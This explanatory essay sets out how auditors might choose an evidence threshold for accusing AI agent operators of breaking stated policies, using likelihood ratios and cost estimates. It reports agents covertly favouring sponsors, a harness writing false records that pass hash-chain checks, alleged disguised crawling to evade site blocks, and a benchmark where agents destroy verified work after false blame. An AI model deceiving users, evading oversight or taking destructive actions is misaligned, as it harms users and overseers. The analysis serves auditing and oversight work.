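# Setting the evidence threshold for accusing an AI agent of breaking its stated policy

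## What it means to accuse an AI agent of breaking its stated policy

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as comparing products, booking travel, editing code or moving money. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and answers for its behaviour. A stated policy is a promise the operator makes about the agent. For example, a shopping service might say that its agent ranks products on merit, and that a sponsor's product therefore ranks first in about one comparison in twenty. This policy covers how often the agent does things as well as what it may do.

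An auditor, who may be a regulator, a customer or a hired examiner, reads the agent's logs or outputs to judge whether the stated policy produced them. If something else did, the agent has deviated, and a public finding of deviation exposes the operator. Because an agent's behaviour is partly random, its logs will sometimes look suspicious when it followed the policy and compliant when it didn't. The auditor therefore has to decide how strong the evidence must be before accusing anyone. A low threshold harms honest operators, while a high one lets deviations through and gives operators less reason to follow their stated policies.

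### Replaying the log of a deterministic machine

The choice of an evidence threshold hardly arises in the older setting of *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007), a system for networks of computers whose owners do not trust one another. Each computer logs every message it receives and sends. Each log entry carries a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the entry and the previous fingerprint, so changing an old entry changes every fingerprint after it. The computer signs its fingerprints and sends them out with its messages. If it later produces a different history, that history will not match the fingerprints it has already signed.

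Other computers act as witnesses. A witness fetches the log, starts a trusted copy of the software from a recorded snapshot, feeds it the recorded inputs and compares its outputs with those in the log. Suppose a server with ten units of storage to lend has already lent five, then grants a request for eight more. No correct copy of the software would have sent that reply. One such mismatch proves a fault because the software is deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same outputs. A computer that fails to answer is "suspected" until it answers, and it becomes "exposed" only when there is proof. Under these rules, Haeberlen and colleagues could guarantee that no correct computer ever exposes another correct one, so false accusations are ruled out by design and nobody has to pick a threshold.

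The guarantee covers only breaches of the rules as written, because replay compares conduct with those rules. If a storage network lets members offer zero space, replay cannot expose a member who offers none and uses everyone else's, even if this goes against the purpose of the scheme. Similarly, if an AI agent's stated policy allows some sponsored picks, making one is not a breach.

Replay also needs a truthful log, and hashes do not guarantee one. In PeerReview, the parties to each message hold signed receipts, which stop a computer from leaving messages out unnoticed. Logs of AI agents mostly lack such a second party. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined sixteen frameworks for running agents and found that in all of them the harness, the software that drives the agent, is the only writer of the record. They then gave one harness a hash chain and made it write false records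 in 28 runs, and the chain verified every time. Records can also be incomplete without bad faith. Another widely used harness, running exactly as released, saved records that lacked some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 runs. Designers of tamper-evident logs know about this gap. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes such a log for AI agents and explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal. The arithmetic below assumes a complete and truthful log, which favors the auditor.

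### Why one mismatch proves little about a random agent

Two years after PeerReview, Backes, Druschel and colleagues (2009) pointed out in *CSAR* that PeerReview wrongly finds faults in honest computers when their software makes random choices. The computer and the witness's copy draw different random numbers, and PeerReview classifies the resulting difference as a fault. Publishing the seed, the number from which a program derives its random sequence, would make the replay match, but it would also let everyone predict the computer's future choices. *CSAR* instead uses a generator that lets a computer prove, after each random number, that the number came from a seed fixed in advance by a joint coin toss, without revealing later numbers.

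That works when all the randomness passes through one generator, but in a language model some of it doesn't. The model writes by drawing each token (a word or piece of a word) from a list of probabilities. A shared seed can fix the draw, but the probabilities themselves vary slightly from run to run. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, traced most of this variation to server load. The number of requests a machine handles at once affects the order in which it adds numbers, and in computer arithmetic a different order gives slightly different sums. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite a test in which one model, always taking the most likely token, gave 80 different outputs over 1,000 runs of the same input.

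Engineers can remove this noise on a fixed setup, as *CoRun* (2026) shows for three models, but an auditor of a commercial service rarely controls the setup. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) likewise treats replay as exact when the auditor can fix the model, the seeds and the serving software, but as only statistical support when the model is hosted. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) accordingly reports the share of actions that match on replay and does not claim to reproduce the run.

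An AI agent can give very different answers to the same question without breaking its policy, as shopping advice shows. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) put 117 real shopping questions to several chatbots three times each. Of all the products named across two ChatGPT answers to the same question, an average of 18% appeared in both. (The true overlap is somewhat higher, since "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" counted as different products.) Repeated ChatGPT answers differed from one another about as much as they differed from Google's AI Overviews. An auditor who asked a question once, repeated it and got a different product would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether the agent broke its policy.

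A single innocent answer is as weak a piece of evidence as a single odd one. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) gave chat models a standing instruction that mentioned sponsoring airlines. In each of 100 trials, each model then recommended either a sponsored flight at $1,200 to $1,500 or a comparable one at $500 to $700. Across ten open models, the share of sponsored recommendations ranged from 17% to 81%. Because even the most compliant model sometimes recommended the cheaper flight, it takes many decisions to establish how often a model favours a sponsor.

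### A shopping agent with 200 logged decisions

Suppose an operator says its shopping agent recommends a sponsor's product in 5% of comparisons. A deviating version would do so in 10%. An auditor counts the sponsored recommendations in a log of 200 independent decisions.

The doubled rate could come from an operator that only sometimes runs a version biased toward sponsors. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, study providers who replace the advertised model with another for a minority of requests. If the substitute favoured sponsors 47% of the time, the average Maier and colleagues measured across their open models, an operator could reach 10% overall by using it in roughly one comparison in eight and handling the other seven honestly.

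An honest log contains 10 sponsored recommendations on average and a deviating log 20, but both counts vary enough to overlap, so any threshold the auditor picks can produce two kinds of error. A false accusation is made against an operator whose agent followed its stated policy, and its rate is the share of honest operators accused. A missed deviation occurs when the auditor fails to accuse an operator whose agent deviated, and its rate is the share of deviating operators not accused. Statisticians treat this problem as a hypothesis test, as do Zhu and colleagues, who cap the rate at which the test flags faithful providers, at 5% in practice, and try to catch as many unfaithful ones as possible within that cap.

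The natural measure of evidence here is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the log is if the agent deviated than if it followed its policy. Each sponsored recommendation is twice as probable under deviation (10% against 5%), so it multiplies the ratio by 2. Each ordinary recommendation is slightly less probable under deviation (90% against 95%), so it multiplies the ratio by about 0.95. For a log with *k* sponsored recommendations,

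$$LR(k)=\left(\frac{0.10}{0.05}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{0.90}{0.95}\right)^{200-k}$$

At 15 sponsored recommendations, this ratio is about 1.5, which is very weak evidence. Each additional sponsored recommendation replaces an ordinary one, so it multiplies the ratio by 2 and divides it by 0.947, an increase by a factor of about 2.11. The ratio reaches 14 at 18 sponsored recommendations and 277 at 22.

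Kaplow (2013) stresses in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* that what counts is the likelihood ratio, not how improbable the evidence looks taken alone. Exactly 18 sponsored recommendations turn up in only 0.6% of honest logs, but also in only 8.7% of deviating logs. The case against the operator rests on the ratio of the second figure to the first.

In a likelihood ratio test, the auditor accuses the agent whenever the likelihood ratio passes a fixed value, the evidence threshold. Since the ratio rises with every sponsored recommendation, the auditor can instead state the threshold as a number of sponsored recommendations.

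| Accuse at or above | Likelihood ratio at exactly this count | False-accusation rate | Missed-deviation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.70 | 13.0% | 5.7% |
| 15 | 1.5 | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| 16 | 3.1 | 4.4% | 14.3% |
| 17 | 6.6 | 2.4% | 20.7% |
| 18 | 14 | 1.2% | 28.5% |
| 19 | 29 | 0.58% | 37.2% |
| 20 | 62 | 0.27% | 46.6% |
| 21 | 131 | 0.12% | 55.9% |
| 22 | 277 | 0.05% | 64.8% |

### From the strength of the evidence to the probability of deviation

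A likelihood ratio of 14 does not mean that the odds are 14 to 1 that the operator cheated. For that the auditor also needs the base rate, the share of audited operators whose agents deviate, as it stood before anyone looked at this log. Bayes' rule joins the two. In the odds form that Kaplow uses, with *D* for deviation, *S* for following the stated policy and *e* for the evidence,

$$\frac{P(D\mid e)}{P(S\mid e)}=\frac{P(D)}{P(S)}\times\frac{P(e\mid D)}{P(e\mid S)}$$

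The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. In Kaplow's example, it snows on a quarter of New Year's Days, so the odds of snow are 1 to 3. A forecast with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises them to 1 to 1, so the probability after the forecast, called the posterior probability, is 50%.

In the shopping agent example, if one operator in ten deviates, the odds of deviation start at 1 to 9. A log with 18 sponsored recommendations multiplies those odds by 14, giving about 1.55 to 1, or a posterior probability of 61%. If only one operator in a hundred deviates, the same log gives a probability of about 12%. An auditor can calculate the likelihood ratio from the stated policy and a guess at the deviation, but base rates for AI agents are hard to find.

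In the table, a threshold of 18 has a false-accusation rate of 1.2%, which means the auditor would accuse 1.2% of honest operators. This rate is easily confused with the share of accusations that are false, which also depends on how many operators deviate. If 100 of 1,000 operators deviate, the auditor would accuse about 11 of the 900 honest ones and about 72 of the 100 others, so about 13% of the accusations would be false. If only 10 of the 1,000 deviate, the auditor would accuse about 12 honest operators and 7 deviating ones, so most of the accusations would be false.

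Accusations are less reliable against operators who only just cross the threshold. If one operator in ten deviates, 13% of all accused operators are honest, but 39% of those with exactly 18 sponsored recommendations are. The overall figure is lower because it includes clear cases, with counts of 22 or 25.

### Trading one error for the other

As the threshold in the table rises, false accusations become rarer and missed deviations become more common. Raising it from 15 to 20 cuts the share of honest operators falsely accused from 7.8% to 0.27%, but increases the share of deviating operators missed from 9.3% to 46.6%. An auditor who judges from 200 decisions and wants almost never to accuse an honest operator will miss about half of the deviating ones.

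No other analysis of the same log avoids this trade-off. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that, when choosing between two fully specified explanations, no test with the same false-alarm rate misses fewer true cases than the likelihood ratio test. If the two explanations specify rates of 5% and 10% and the log holds 200 independent decisions, choosing a threshold means choosing a row of the table or randomising between neighbouring rows.

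More evidence lowers both error rates. With 400 decisions and a threshold of 30, the same proportion as 15 in 200, the false-accusation rate drops from 7.8% to 1.9% and the missed-deviation rate from 9.3% to 3.6%, so an auditor may prefer to wait for more evidence. The extra decisions have to be independent, though. If the agent reused stored answers and the log recorded each of 200 answers twice, the 400 entries would give the auditor no more information than the original 200.

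Better evidence can reduce errors as much as a longer log can. Suppose the auditor looks only at comparisons in which the sponsor's product was plainly the worse buy, and that an honest agent recommends it in 1% of those and a deviating one in 6%. The gap is still five percentage points, but the honest agent's count varies much less by chance. Over 200 such decisions, accusing an agent that recommends the sponsor's product 6 or more times gives a false-accusation rate of 1.6% and a missed-deviation rate of 1.8%.

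Poor measurement can instead hide a breach. A person or program has to decide whether each answer counts as a sponsored recommendation. Maier and colleagues used a second language model to label the answers, but in their first attempt its output limit was too low for it to finish. They measured a sponsored rate of 4.7%, while the earlier study they were reproducing implied about 65%. An auditor whose labeling had the same fault would have found that an agent making frequent sponsored recommendations complied with a stated limit of 5%.

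## Estimating what a false accusation costs an honest operator

To choose a threshold from the table, an auditor has to decide how many missed deviations it would accept to avoid one false accusation. Capping the false-accusation rate at, say, 5% also implies such a tradeoff. Most evidence about the harm a false accusation does comes from finance, where regulators have accused firms for decades and share prices show what investors expected each accusation to cost.

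### What the operator and its users lose

The sanction is the easiest part to estimate because the auditor sets it, whether as a fine, a suspension or removal from an approved list. Customers may also leave, and partners may end contracts. The operator has to pay people to answer the charge. Since replay cannot clear an agent that makes random choices, the operator may need to collect thousands of new decisions or open its systems to examiners. If someone blocks the agent, users lose a service that worked. Some damage remains even after the auditor withdraws the accusation, since people who read it may never hear of the withdrawal.

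The harm to the operator depends on who learns of the accusation. In a private query, the auditor shows the operator the suspicious log and asks for an explanation, which mostly takes up staff time. A recorded suspicion, like PeerReview's "suspected" status, goes into a register, and the operator loses customers over it only if customers or partners can read the register. An exposure is public, so marketplaces drop the agent, security companies add it to blocklists and journalists repeat the story. If the auditor later withdraws the finding, it cannot also withdraw the delistings, blocklist entries and articles that followed.

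### Share prices after findings of misconduct

*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) examines enforcement announcements made in Britain by the Financial Services Authority and the London Stock Exchange between 2001 and early 2011. Unusually, both bodies announced a case only after they had established misconduct and set the payment, so investors learned of both at the same time. Of 341 announcements, the study uses the 40 that concerned listed companies, stated the full payment, and had no leaks or other company news that could confuse the results.

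Over the three days around an announcement, the company's shares fell by an average of 1.68% after adjusting for market movements. Fines averaged 0.15% of the company's market value and compensation 0.12%. The remaining 1.41% is the reputational loss, about nine times the fine. This loss was 2.31% in the 26 cases where a company had wronged its own customers or investors. There was no measurable loss in the 14 cases where only outsiders suffered, such as those involving weak controls on money laundering. An agent that secretly favours sponsors wrongs the people it serves, so 2.31% is the better guide for the shopping agent.

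Armour and colleagues found no relation between the size of the payment and the reputational loss, so their results don't support estimating the loss by multiplying a planned fine by nine. A sample of forty cases could easily have missed a modest relation, but it gives an auditor no reason to expect that halving the fine would halve the loss.

*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examines all 585 American firms that federal authorities took action against between 1978 and 2002 for misstating their accounts. For the 384 with enough data, share prices fell by an average of 38% in total on the days when news of the case came out. The paper attributes about a quarter of this loss to investors correcting for the false accounts, 9% to expected legal penalties and two-thirds to lost reputation.

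The two multiples are similar, but lost reputation cost the American firms about 25% of their value, some eighteen times the British figure. The American offences were all accounting violations, most with fraud charges, and 34% of the firms filed for bankruptcy during the study period. Size may also matter, since Armour and colleagues found that bigger companies lost a smaller share of their value. The median company in their sample was worth £19 billion, so a small AI operator could lose a considerably larger share of its value.

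### Why an honest operator's loss may differ

Nearly all of these firms had presumably done something wrong, since the British companies typically settled without contesting the case and the American sample leaves out investigations that the authorities dropped. An honest operator might suffer the same initial fall, because outsiders cannot yet tell it from a guilty one. But it has a better chance of recovering, because it can contest the finding and customers can see that the service still works as promised. The measured losses may therefore be higher than those an honest operator would suffer.

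They may also understate the harm to everyone else. The same fall in sales does more harm when the operator is honest, because its customers give up a service that was as good as they thought, whereas customers who leave a firm that cheated them stop paying for something they were not getting.

The damage also depends on how reliable people think the accusation is. Deffains and Fluet (2012), in *The Role of Social Interactions in the Design of Legal Regimes*, model people who want others to think them conscientious. The public can see whether a court has held someone liable, but not how careful that person is. Stigma is how much worse the public thinks of someone who has been held liable than of someone who hasn't. At any given level of care in the population, a ruling carries less stigma if courts hold people liable merely for causing harm than if they must find carelessness, because careful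 people cause accidents too.

The same reasoning applies to the shopping agents if customers know the auditor's error rates and know that one operator in ten deviates. With *S* again standing for following the stated policy, the stigma is

$$\Delta = P(S\mid \text{not accused})-P(S\mid \text{accused})$$

At a threshold of 15 sponsored recommendations, 99% of the operators the auditor doesn't accuse are honest, compared with 44% of those it accuses, a gap of 55 percentage points. At a threshold of 18, the figures are 97% and 13%, a gap of 84 points. Each false accusation therefore carries about one and a half times as much stigma at the higher threshold, but there are less than a sixth as many, so the total stigma on honest operators falls by about three-quarters. Customers who ignore error rates would treat both accusations alike, so an operator accused at the lower threshold would lose as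 much as one accused at the higher threshold.

### Investigations that ended without charges

Solomon and Soltes (2021), in *Is "Not Guilty" the Same as "Innocent"?*, come closer to measuring the cost of a false accusation. They used confidential records of fraud investigations by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, including those that led to nothing. Among firms that the SEC never charged, those that voluntarily disclosed the investigation underperformed those that kept quiet by 11.7% over the following year. The sample covered 618 investigations at 587 firms, and only a quarter of the investigations ended in enforcement, according to *Moral* in Today's General Counsel.

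The damage does not seem to have faded quickly. In an earlier draft of the study, according to IR Magazine, the gap was almost 7% after two months and 12.7% after a year, and chief executives of disclosing firms were nearly 14% more likely to lose their jobs within two years. According to the University of Sydney Business School's 2019 abstract of *Is "Not Guilty" the Same as "Innocent"?*, investors could partly tell which investigations would end in sanctions. An honest firm may therefore lose less on the news than a guilty one.

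The 11.7% is still a rough figure for an honest operator. Firms chose whether to disclose, and those already in trouble may have been more likely to do so. If so, their shares would have lagged anyway. Some of the uncharged firms may also have been guilty.

Calling an accusation a suspicion does not appear to reduce the harm once it is public. When firms in Karpoff and colleagues' sample announced an informal SEC inquiry, their shares fell by an average of 15.8% in a day, about as much as when they announced a formal investigation. All of these firms later faced enforcement, so their investors may have had other reasons to worry.

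Secrecy makes more difference. According to *Undisclosed SEC Investigations* (2020), only SEC staff, the firm's senior managers and its outside lawyers know about an active investigation unless the firm discloses it. The same research, summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Insider Trading and Undisclosed SEC Probes* (2020), found no market reaction when such an investigation opened, but insiders sold unusually large amounts of stock, and those who sold avoided significant losses. A private query therefore does little harm to an operator's reputation at first, provided the people who know about it keep quiet and do not act on it.

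### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

In August 2025 Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for millions of websites, publicly accused Perplexity, an AI service that answers questions by reading web pages, of crawling covertly. Corral, Singhal and colleagues set out Cloudflare's case in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*. Customers had complained that Perplexity still reached their pages after they had blocked both of its declared crawlers. Cloudflare then bought new domains that no search engine had indexed, barred all automated visitors and asked Perplexity about the sites. Perplexity gave detailed answers about their content.

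Cloudflare also said Perplexity was sending 3 to 6 million requests a day from software disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser, on top of 20 to 25 million from its declared crawler. It identified the disguised traffic using machine learning and network signals. When Cloudflare made the accusation, it removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and added the disguised crawler to a blocking rule available to every customer, including those on free plans.

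Perplexity replied in *Agents or Bots?* (2025) that most of this traffic was not its own. It argued that Cloudflare had confused it with other users of BrowserBase, which rents out cloud-based web browsers. Perplexity put its use of BrowserBase at fewer than 45,000 requests a day, which is at most 1.5% of the disguised traffic. It also argued that fetching a page because a user has just asked about it is not crawling, and complained that Cloudflare had hidden its methods and declined to answer questions. A spokesperson quoted by CyberScoop went further, saying that Cloudflare's screenshots showed "that no content was accessed" and that the bot "isn't even ours".

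Perplexity's reply is more persuasive about the amount of traffic than about the test sites. Cloudflare's method recognises disguised visitors by their network behaviour, so it could well lump different BrowserBase customers together, and Cloudflare's post gives no error rate for it. But misattributing millions of requests would not explain how Perplexity came to describe brand-new, unlisted sites. The occasional use of BrowserBase that Perplexity acknowledges could explain those visits. The two companies contradict each other on whether Perplexity obtained any content at all, and an outsider cannot settle the question from their statements.

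If Perplexity is right about the traffic and wrong about the test sites, Cloudflare caught a real breach of website owners' instructions but overstated it at least 65-fold, and customers deciding whether to block Perplexity relied on the larger number. Perplexity pointed out that its users lose access to information when someone blocks their assistant, though neither company estimated how many people this affected. It also suggested that Cloudflare wanted publicity. An accuser who benefits from the accusation, as a rival would, may well make it on weaker evidence. Perplexity said Cloudflare should "just ask", which would have taken both companies very little effort.

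### When the accusation reaches the agent

Operators increasingly use AI agents to maintain their own systems, so an agent may have to handle an auditor's complaint. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do when someone wrongly blames them for a fault. Each of its 365 tasks begins with work that has been verified as correct, which the agent has either just completed or inherited with supporting records. A message then blames that work for a later problem without saying what to change. The agent cannot access the system that holds the facts refuting the charge, so it should leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

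In one task, a manager blames a website's security certificate for a mismatch. There is no replacement certificate, so removing this one would cut off secure access to the site. To measure the harm, the researchers replayed 60 secure connections afterwards. All 60 succeeded if the agent had left the certificate in place and failed if it had removed or altered it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol recognised the problem but deleted the certificate anyway.

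The researchers ran fourteen models in Claude Code, a widely used harness. The share of runs in which the agent damaged correct work ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.06% for MiniMax-M2.7. Even in runs where the agent had cited the evidence for its work before changing anything, Sonnet 5 did damage 8% of the time and MiniMax-M2.7 19%. Harm was greater when the accusation came from someone in authority, and agents were especially likely to accept the blame and do damage when the accusation appeared in the project's standing instructions. An operator that saved a regulator's notice among its agent's project files would create both conditions.

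Simple safeguards prevented most of the damage. Across two models and four harnesses, agents without safeguards damaged correct work in 41.9% of runs. A written rule requiring new, checkable evidence before reversing verified work cut this to 13.2%. A gate that blocked irreversible actions when the agent seemed to be confessing falsely or ignoring evidence cut it to 10.8% and reduced measured harm by 74%.

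These rates do not predict what would happen in an audit. The accusations concerned technical faults rather than breaches of a stated policy, and no person had to approve the agent's actions. Every accusation was also false, so an agent that always refused to change anything would have done well. But Mao and colleagues identify a way for even a private query to harm users, if the operator passes it to an agent that can change live systems.

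### A cost range for the shopping agent's operator

Suppose the honest operator's business is worth $20 million and the fine for deviation is $100,000. Suppose also that its users together get $100,000 a week more value from its service than from the next best one. These figures are illustrative, as are the staff and legal costs below.

For an exposure, the low estimate of lost reputation uses Armour and colleagues' 2.31% of the company's value, or about $460,000. The high estimate uses Solomon and Soltes' 11.7%, or $2.34 million. Share prices reflect both immediate losses and losses investors expect to last after exoneration, so the table combines lost customers, lost partners and lasting damage in one row. For users, the table assumes that a partner carrying 40% of the service's traffic blocks the agent for one to ten weeks.

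| Cost in thousands of dollars (illustrative) | Private query | Recorded suspicion | Exposure that others copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanction | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Answering and clearing the charge | 5–30 | 30–150 | 100–400 |
| Lost customers and partners, including lasting damage | 0 | 0–2,340 | 460–2,340 |
| Harm to users | 0–30 | 0–400 | 40–400 |
| Total | 5–60 | 30–2,890 | 700–3,240 |

The range for a recorded suspicion is wide because the cost depends on who can read the register. If only the auditor and the operator can read it, the entry costs little more than a private query. If the public can read it, the operator is in much the same position as the uncharged firms that disclosed an investigation. The $30,000 of possible harm to users from a private query covers about two days of lost service if the operator's own agent breaks something while responding.

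An exposure could cost more than the high estimate. The 25% reputational loss in Karpoff and colleagues' study would bring the total to about $6 million. The table also leaves out honest activity that operators abandon for fear of sanctions.

A regulator concerned with everyone's losses should use smaller numbers, because someone else receives the fine and some departing customers move to rivals. If rivals gain half of the operator's reputational loss, an exposure costs society about $0.4 million to $2 million.

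At a threshold of 18 sponsored recommendations, the false-accusation rate is 1.2%. If the auditor exposes every operator it accuses, the average cost to an honest operator and its users is $8,000 to $39,000 per audit. If the auditor sends a private query instead, the average is $60 to $720.

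## Turning the two costs into a threshold

Suppose a marketplace must decide whether to keep sending shoppers to an agent whose log looks suspicious. Stopping prevents harm if the agent has broken its stated policy, but damages a good service if it hasn't. Kaplow treats drug approval, merger review and nuclear plant licensing as decisions of this kind, and compares them to a doctor's choice of treatment, because they govern what happens next. Assume for now that operators behave the same way wherever the auditor sets the threshold, so deterrence plays no part. The right threshold then depends on the base rate and on how much harm each kind of error does.

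### Pricing a missed deviation

A deviation that the auditor misses keeps doing harm until someone catches it, so its cost is the harm per action multiplied by the number of actions the agent takes before then.

The shopping agent's deviation adds five sponsored recommendations to every 100 comparisons. Suppose each one costs the user $4 on average, through a higher price or a worse product. The harm is then 20 cents per comparison, or $20,000 a week for an agent that makes 100,000 comparisons a week. Suppose also that the next audit is 26 weeks away and will catch the deviation, and that in any week there is a 5% chance that a customer or journalist catches it first. (All these figures are illustrative.) With *h* for the harm per action, *n* for actions per week, *q* for the weekly chance of discovery and *T* for the weeks until the next audit, the cost of a missed deviation is

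$$C_M = h\,n\,\frac{1-(1-q)^{T}}{q}$$

The fraction is the expected number of weeks the deviation lasts, here 14.7, so the cost is about $295,000. With audits every 13 weeks it would be about $195,000, so an auditor who returns more often can require stronger evidence each time. If the next audit might also miss the deviation, the cost is higher, about $345,000 at the 56% miss rate that a threshold of 21 gives.

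Kaplow counts only the harm that acting would avoid, minus any benefit it would destroy. The $295,000 figure therefore applies only if an accusation makes the operator return to its stated policy while users keep the service. If the auditor could only cut the agent off, users would escape a deviation that costs them $20,000 a week but lose the honest service's $100,000-a-week advantage over the next best one. Blocking the agent would be a mistake even if the auditor had proof of the deviation.

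### Deriving the rule

Let *C<sub>F</sub>* be the cost of a false accusation. After seeing the evidence *e*, an auditor who accuses makes a mistake only if the operator followed its stated policy (*S*), so the expected cost of accusing is *P(S | e)* × *C<sub>F</sub>*. An auditor who does nothing makes a mistake only if the agent deviated (*D*), at an expected cost of *P(D | e)* × *C<sub>M</sub>*. Accusing is the cheaper choice when

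$$P(D\mid e)\,C_M > P(S\mid e)\,C_F$$

Dividing both sides by *P(S | e)* and by *C<sub>M</sub>* puts the odds of deviation on the left and the cost ratio on the right:

$$\frac{P(D\mid e)}{P(S\mid e)} > \frac{C_F}{C_M}$$

Expanding the left side by Bayes' rule and moving the odds before the evidence to the right gives the threshold:

$$LR(e) > \frac{P(S)}{P(D)}\times\frac{C_F}{C_M}$$

The auditor should accuse when the likelihood ratio exceeds the number of honest operators for each deviating one, times the number of missed deviations that would together do as much harm as one false accusation.

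In 1968, the legal scholar John Kaplan compared the two expected costs in this way for criminal trials. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, in *Legal Probabilism*, if convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 90%. Kaplow's rule for future conduct includes the base rate explicitly and gives the threshold as a likelihood ratio.

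The rule can justify acting on very little evidence. In one of Kaplow's examples, a patient is four times as likely to be healthy as ill, and leaving the illness untreated would do a hundred times as much harm as treating a healthy person. The required likelihood ratio is 4 × 0.01, or 0.04. An uninformative test has a ratio of 1, which is already above 0.04, so the doctor should treat the patient even without evidence of illness. By the same reasoning, a bank might suspend an agent that can empty customers' accounts on evidence far too weak to justify suspending a shopping agent.

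### Thresholds for the shopping agent

If 5% of operators deviate, there are 19 honest operators for each deviating one. With equal costs, the likelihood ratio has to exceed 19 to justify an accusation. A log with 18 sponsored recommendations has a ratio of 14 and a log with 19 has a ratio of 29, so the auditor should accuse when a log has 19 or more sponsored recommendations.

| Cost of a false accusation relative to a missed deviation | Required probability of deviation | Required likelihood ratio | Accuse at or above | False accusations per 1,000 operators | Missed deviations per 1,000 operators |
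|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth | 17% | 3.8 | 17 | 23 | 10 |
| Equal | 50% | 19 | 19 | 6 | 19 |
| Five times | 83% | 95 | 21 | 1 | 28 |

If the two costs are equal, the auditor accuses whenever the agent more likely than not broke its policy. This is the usual reading of preponderance of the evidence, the civil-law standard.

The number of errors of each kind depends on the base rate and on how well the log separates honest agents from deviating ones, as well as on the cost ratio. In the last row of the table, a cost ratio of five produces about 25 missed deviations for each false accusation, not five. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about trials, where a 90% threshold doesn't guarantee nine false acquittals for every false conviction.

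Adding up the costs confirms the result for the five-to-one case. Of 1,000 operators, 950 are honest and 50 deviate. Counting each missed deviation as one unit and each false accusation as five, the total is about 46 at a threshold of 19, 36 at 20, 34 at 21 and 35 at 22, so being off by one adds little. Setting the threshold two too high adds about 4 units, while setting it two too low adds 12, so an unsure auditor in this position should lean toward the higher number. At 18 the total is more than 70, which is worse than never accusing anyone. Never accusing anyone would miss all 50 deviating operators but harm no honest ones, for a total of 50.

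Rough cost estimates are good enough for the same reason. One more sponsored recommendation roughly doubles the likelihood ratio, so doubling the cost ratio raises the threshold by only about one. A false exposure costs society an estimated $0.4 million to $2 million, or 1.4 to 6.8 times the $295,000 cost of a missed deviation. Across that range, the threshold stays between 19 and 21 sponsored recommendations. Errors in the base rate have a similarly small effect. At a cost ratio of five to one, the threshold is 20 if 10% of operators deviate and 23 if 1% do.

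### Disagreements about the cost ratio

Kaplan's rule counts only mistakes, but correct decisions have costs and benefits too. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025) gives a calculation that includes both. The cost of a false accusation becomes the difference in value between wrongly accusing an honest operator and rightly leaving it alone, and the cost of a missed deviation becomes the difference between missing it and catching it. In one example Jellema cites, a false conviction scores −10, a false acquittal −1, a true acquittal 0 and a true conviction +1. Counting only the errors gives a threshold of 91%, and counting all four outcomes lowers it to 83%.

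For an auditor, the correction may instead raise the cost ratio, because catching a deviating operator still takes staff time and disrupts its users. If this costs $95,000, catching the deviation saves only $200,000 of the $295,000, and the ratio rises by almost half.

Some harms have no market price, and people who bear different risks weigh them very differently. In a survey Jellema describes about physical restraints in psychiatric hospitals, the median former patient thought one unnecessary restraint was as bad as 141 failures to restrain someone who needed it. The median doctor thought one such failure was as bad as seven unnecessary restraints. If operators and users disagreed as much about the shopping agent, users with the doctors' ratio would want a threshold of 16, and operators with the patients' ratio would want 26. A threshold of 26 would miss about nine in ten deviating operators.

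Since no survey will settle such a dispute, Jellema proposes adjusting the costs and the threshold together until both seem reasonable. He tries this on an imaginary law that lets courts detain repeat violent offenders for up to two years to prevent new crimes. He first treats failing to detain a dangerous person as ten times as bad as detaining a harmless one, which puts the threshold for detention at a 10% probability of violence. He finds this far too low, and sees that the tenfold figure came from comparing a killing with three days' commitment. Costs that fit a two-year detention and less serious assaults give a threshold of 52%.

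An auditor could abuse this method by choosing a threshold first and inventing costs to match. Jellema's revision is convincing because he can point to what was wrong with the old number, and an auditor who changes a cost estimate should have to do the same.

### Capping false accusations instead

Neyman and Pearson's *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* sets out the reasoning behind caps on false alarms like the one Zhu and colleagues use. A cap can be applied without a base rate or numerical weights for the two errors. Neyman and Pearson looked for rules of behaviour that would rarely go wrong in the long run, without hoping to learn whether any particular hypothesis was true. They wrote that whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one depends on the consequences, and they left the investigator to strike the balance and decide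 how low the cap should be.

With a cap of 1%, the shopping auditor would need a threshold of 19, since 18 would accuse 1.2% of honest operators. Equal costs at a 5% base rate also give 19, but that result depends on the base rate. If 20% of operators deviated, the equal-cost threshold would fall to 17 and the false-accusation rate would rise from 0.58% to 2.4%. Honest operators would be about four times as likely to be accused because more of the other operators deviated. Under the cap, the threshold would stay at 19 and the false-accusation rate at 0.58%.

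The best argument for a cap is that an auditor's two kinds of mistake harm different people. Birnbaum (1977) gives, as a standard use of Neyman and Pearson's theory, a lamp manufacturer who tests a sample before deciding whether to sell a batch. The manufacturer bears most of the cost of both scrapping good lamps and angering customers with bad ones, so it can trade one mistake against the other as it likes. But an honest operator that loses its business to a false accusation gains nothing from the deviations the auditor catches elsewhere, and can reasonably object to a calculation that uses those catches to justify its loss.

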